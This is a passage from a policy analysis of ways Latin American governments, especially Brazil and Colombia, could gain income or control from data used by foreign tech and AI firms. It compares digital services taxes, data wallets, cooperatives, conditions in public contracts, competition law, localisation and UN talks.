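Since 2024, Colombia has unilaterally taxed foreign companies that earn more than a set amount from selling digital services or advertising to its residents. These companies must either accept a 10% deduction from those payments or pay 3% of their Colombian sales. The 3% rate would raise $3,000 if Lucía's bank spent $100,000 on a US model, but nothing from Lucía's free chats, because there is no sale to tax.

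Brazil has no digital services tax, but companies there pay a 10% contribution on many payments they send abroad for technology and services, and the state uses the money for research. The Supreme Court upheld a broad version of this charge in August 2025, and Netflix then recorded a cost of about $619 million for payments since 2022. This older charge can raise more than a digital services tax. If Google's Brazilian subsidiary sells $100 of advertising and sends $75 of it to its parent for technology, the 10% charge raises $7.50, while a 3% digital services tax on the sales would raise $3.

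A 3% tax on Meta's revenue would raise roughly 44 cents a year per Facebook user, based on the company's figures for its "Rest of World" group. That group is the closest match to Latin America in Meta's 2023 annual report, and it had $14.65 billion in revenue and about a billion Facebook users.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Revenue per Facebook user, Instagram included | $14.65 a year |
| Sales in Brazil, with 102 million users | About $1.5 billion |
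| 3% of those sales | About $45 million |
| Tax per user | 44 cents a year |

The true figure is probably higher. Brazilians are richer than the average user in that group, and Meta counts revenue by the advertiser's address, so it records a Chinese shop's spending on ads for Brazilians under Asia. Even if Brazilian users brought in twice the average, the tax would raise 88 cents per user. A tax on Google would raise at most about $1.13 per user, assuming that all $20 billion Alphabet earns in Latin America and Canada came from Latin America's 530 million internet users. At $45 million a year, Meta's tax would take more than four years to cover the price of Brazil's R$1 billion supercomputer.

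Platforms may also pass the tax on to advertisers. Google has added surcharges to advertisers' bills in several countries with such taxes, including one of 2% in the United Kingdom. If it did the same in Brazil, the shop chain in Recife would pay much of a tax meant for Google.

The larger objection is that the United States may retaliate. In 2020 US trade officials investigated Brazil for considering a digital services tax, and dropped the case in 2021 because Brazil had not adopted one. In June 2025 Canada abandoned its 3% tax two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Argentina would give up most such taxes under its pending agreement with the United States.

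A dispute with Washington has already brought Brazil a 25% US tariff on certain goods. It took effect on 22 July 2026 after a year-long investigation into Brazil's policies on digital trade, intellectual property and the environment, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unveils 25 pct tariffs on certain goods from Brazil* (2026). Coffee, beef and some orange products were exempt. If exporters absorbed the whole tariff, they would lose $45 million on just $180 million of goods (less than half a percent of what Brazil sells to the United States in a year). A tax on Meta would not be worth that loss.

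Supporters of the tax can reply that Brazil faced these tariffs even though it had no such tax, so holding back did not protect it. In *Governo brasileiro acredita que novo tarifaço dos EUA busca proteger big techs* (2026), the newspaper Diario de Pernambuco reported that Brazil's government believed in November 2026 that a new round of US tariffs was meant to protect large technology companies. Its foreign ministry thought Washington also wanted a deal on critical minerals. If the United States has several reasons for tariffs, giving way on one may achieve little.

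### Paying people through data wallets

A tax goes to the treasury, while a data wallet is supposed to pay Lucía herself. In 2025 Brazil announced a small pilot through Dataprev, a state company that processes social security records, and DrumWave, a California company. Under the plan, people taking out payroll loans could store the loan data in a digital wallet, receive offers for it from companies, and choose whether to sell. A 2023 bill in the Chamber would go further and treat personal data as property. No Brazilian law requires companies to buy data this way, so those that already have it have little reason to pay.

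Da Silva and Núñez are more hopeful about selling data. They argue that data marketplaces could raise productivity and that they need transparent prices. But they explain that detailed records let companies charge more to customers who are willing to pay more. Suppose Lucía sells her financial records for $5, and a lender learns from them that she has no savings and few other ways to borrow. If the lender then charges her two percentage points more on a $1,000 loan, she pays about $20 a year in extra interest.

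The ANPD's reasoning about iris scans also applies here, since people who urgently need money are the most likely to sell and the least able to refuse a bad offer. Defenders of wallets can fairly answer that lenders and advertisers already get much of this data for free. That is a good reason to let people see who holds their data and to block some uses of it. It is a weaker reason to pay them, since the payment may be tiny and may make a sale harder to undo.

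### Bargaining as a group

Lucía would have more influence if she negotiated as part of a group, as copyright owners have long done. EGEDA Brasil, a non-profit association of audiovisual rights holders, collects money when others retransmit its members' works or show them in public. It also commented on the AI bill, whose authors expected similar societies to negotiate with AI companies.

A data cooperative would apply the same idea to other records. For example, 200 coffee farmers near Medellín could pool their soil and harvest data. A foreign maker of farm software would negotiate with the cooperative, which could ask for money, free software or a copy of the results. A data trust is similar, except that trustees hold the data and have a legal duty to act in the members' interest.

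Colombia has proposed a more limited role for such intermediaries. It told a United Nations working group that they could use technical measures and contracts to guarantee that transfers comply with privacy rules (Gurumurthy, 2026, *Why a cross-track approach is necessary*). These intermediaries would check the terms of an exchange without trying to improve the price.

The main weakness of group bargaining is that buyers may find substitute data elsewhere. In the worked example of ten equal countries, a single country that withdrew its data had almost no leverage, and 200 farmers have less unless their coffee is unusual. Group bargaining suits data that nobody else can supply, such as recordings in a language with few speakers. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, recorded hundreds of hours of Māori speech, built its own speech recognition and licenses the data only on terms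 that benefit Māori. A Quechua community could do the same, but if it refused every commercial offer, it would control its data without earning income from it.

### Conditions in public contracts

Governments can bargain without creating a new body, because they hold valuable data and sign large contracts. The hospital in Santiago could let the foreign firm train on its scans for five years and, in return, ask for free use of the finished model, a copy of the cleaned data and a share of sales. Barcelona has done something similar with its suppliers. It required Vodafone, for example, to give the city the data it collected while providing public services.

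The hospital can estimate a reasonable price from what the firm would otherwise have to spend. If radiologists have already marked the tumours on 50,000 scans, and marking one takes five minutes, that is about 4,200 hours of work. At a hypothetical $40 an hour, the firm would have to spend around $167,000 to reproduce the labels, even if it found the scans elsewhere. That figure is a minimum for negotiations, and a hospital that accepts only a conference invitation and some publicity is undercharging.

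Brazil attaches conditions to its Redata tax break, and its 2021 security rules require federal agencies that use cloud services to keep certain data, or a copy, in Brazil. Such conditions are relatively safe under the data chapters of the main trade agreements, which exclude government purchasing and government records. However, the CPTPP's purchasing chapter bans "offsets", such as requiring the winning bidder to invest locally. That ban probably doesn't apply when a hospital supplies data instead of buying something, but the hospital's lawyers would need to check.

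The usual objection is that firms will go to a less demanding hospital. Standard terms for all of a country's public hospitals would make that harder. Small hospitals would also benefit because they often have nobody who can negotiate a licence for an AI model.

### Competition law and access to data

On 3 December 2026 Brazil's Chamber of Deputies passed Bill No. 4675/25, on competition in digital markets, and sent it to the Senate. The bill resembles the European Union's Digital Markets Act and faces similar resistance from large US companies, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Câmara dos Deputados aprova regulação econômica das big techs* (2026). Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais* describes how the bill would work.

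A new unit inside the competition authority, Cade, would investigate which companies are "systemically relevant" and what special duties they should have. Cade's existing tribunal would make the final decision. One possible duty is interoperability with competitors' systems. For example, Cade might order the company behind a dominant phone system to give a small payment app in Recife the same technical access as its own app. The small company might have to pay for this access, because deputies rejected a proposal from the left-wing party PSOL to ban such charges.

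Deputies also rejected proposals to weaken the bill. One would have let Cade designate a company only after a final conviction for breaking competition law, and another would have given Congress the last word on each designation. Critics think the bill gives officials too much power. *Câmara aprova projeto que amplia poder estatal sobre big techs* (Abrão, 2026) presents it mainly as an expansion of state control. The government answers that Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom have recently adapted their competition laws in the same way, and that platforms active in shopping, payments, advertising and phones at once can use one business to block rivals in another.

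The bill addresses the returns to scale and switching costs that keep local firms small, though it would not bring the state regular income. It may also be easier to defend than a tax aimed at foreigners, since the government's original draft set a threshold of R$5 billion in Brazilian revenue, which Mercado Libre easily exceeds.

However, data access duties can benefit large companies. Gurumurthy cites a warning, in research for the European Parliament, that interoperability could concentrate even more data in large firms. If Cade ordered Mercado Libre to share sellers' data with any competitor the sellers chose, Amazon could be among the recipients. The European Union's Data Act deals with this by barring the largest platforms from receiving data under its sharing rules.

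### What data localisation would cost

Brazil came close to imposing a general duty to store data locally after Edward Snowden exposed US surveillance in 2013. The government wanted the power to make internet companies store Brazilians' data in the country, but dropped the idea before Congress passed the internet law of 2014.

Two estimates from that period suggest what the proposal would have cost. ECIPE, a free-trade think tank in Brussels, calculated in 2014 that it would reduce Brazil's output by 0.2%, or by 0.8% if localisation applied across the whole economy. At today's output of about $2.2 trillion, those losses would be roughly $4.4 billion and $17.6 billion a year. A Google-funded study by Leviathan Security found that Brazilian companies would have had to pay 54.6% more for cloud servers at home than for the cheapest ones abroad. If the shop chain in Recife spent $20,000 a year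 on servers in Virginia, it would pay about $31,000 for servers in Brazil.

ECIPE simulated a rule that Brazil never adopted, so its figures depend heavily on its assumptions about how much restrictions reduce productivity. Google had an obvious interest in the other study's result, but the direction of that result is plausible because Amazon has long charged over 50% more for an ordinary server in São Paulo than in Virginia. More data centres in Brazil may narrow this price gap.

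Localisation does give local data centres a guaranteed market, as its supporters argue, but much of the income would still go to foreign owners, and the CLOUD Act would still apply to American ones. The case for localisation is strongest for a limited set of public records, such as court files and medical data.

### How the instruments compare

The table gives rough judgements, assuming that one government acts alone.

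| Instrument | Likely income | Effect on control | Legal risk under trade agreements | Cost to local firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to authors | Little for most; more for large publishers | Authors can refuse | Medium, if the law pays only some foreigners | High for AI start-ups without an exemption |
| 3% digital services tax | Tens of millions of dollars per large platform in Brazil | None | Low under the CPTPP; high under Argentina's pending US agreement | Higher advertising prices |
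| Data wallet | A few dollars per person | Small | Low | Low |
| Cooperative or trust | Small, unless the data is scarce | Large for scarce data | Low | Low |
| Public contract conditions | Depends on the data; includes free services | Large for public data | Low | Low |
| Competition duties | None for the state | Medium | Low | Low for small firms, which may gain |
| General localisation | Some tax from data centres | Small | High for Mexico, Peru and Chile | High |

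A country can face retaliation even when its legal risk is low. Brazil belongs to neither the USMCA nor the CPTPP, so it broke no promise on data flows, yet it faced tariffs partly over its digital policies. Public contract conditions and cooperatives carry less risk because they cover specific data and apply to any company that wants it.

### Talks at the United Nations

If governments acted together, they would face less risk of retaliation, and companies would find it harder to switch to another country's data. Trade agreements are poorly suited to this because those with data rules cover only some countries, as Bovarini, Johnson and colleagues (2026) note in *The Future of Data Governance for Development*.

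In 2024 the UN General Assembly asked the Commission on Science and Technology for Development to set up a working group on data governance. The group has 27 government members, including Brazil, Colombia, Cuba, Ecuador and Peru, and 27 members from business, universities, technical bodies and civil society. ECLAC is an observer, according to UNCTAD's *Working group on data governance at all levels*. The group can recommend principles, ways to make national systems work together, rules for safe data flows and "considerations of sharing the benefits of data", but it cannot require anyone to pay.

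The group's 2025 summary of 23 submissions on benefit-sharing counted social, cultural and environmental gains as benefits, as well as money, and called for more research on who gains from data, according to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*. In June 2026, members discussed a first draft of their report to the General Assembly, according to UNCTAD's *6th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*. They were still preparing it when they met on 8 and 9 September, according to UNCTAD's *7th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*.

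Brazil has the most influence of the Latin American members. It co-leads the discussion on benefits with a business representative. After the first chair, Péter Major, died, the Commission's officers nominated a Brazilian ambassador, Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota, as interim chair. Brazil also wants stronger language on technology. In April 2026 it objected to the words "voluntary" and "mutually agreed" in passages on technology transfer, according to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development's *Report on the twenty-ninth session* (2026). Those words leave the decision with whoever owns the technology.

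ECLAC's own paper for the Commission puts more weight on giving local scientists and firms access to data that already exists in the region. *Inputs to UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance at All Levels* (2026), by the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, concentrates on how the economic and social benefits could reach the Global South more fairly. Gurumurthy, who belongs to the working group, wants collective rights over data for communities and countries, and weaker trade secret protection for companies' datasets.

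Supporters of open flows would rely mainly on privacy law. According to Gurumurthy, Canada recommends strong protection for personal data but warns against localisation, and Finland emphasises each person's control over their own data. The International Chamber of Commerce expects data to circulate freely once countries align their privacy rules. The chatbot company could follow this advice and still owe Colombia nothing for Lucía's chats. Gurumurthy objects to this, while supporters of open flows say the gains come from the services that data makes possible.

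The United States has resisted a larger role for the group. At its first meeting, US officials said that data governance was a national matter and that the group should share information and build skills instead of writing universal principles. They also wanted any summary of members' disagreements to require unanimous approval. The group later allowed its chair to describe unresolved disputes in a separate note.

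A fund for genetic data shows how hard it is to get companies to pay, even when governments agree that they should. At a UN biodiversity conference in Cali, Colombia, in 2024, governments agreed that large companies that profit from digital records of genetic sequences should contribute 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue, with at least half of the money intended for Indigenous peoples and local communities. Payment is voluntary. The Cali Fund opened in February 2025 and received its first contribution that November, $1,000 from a British start-up.
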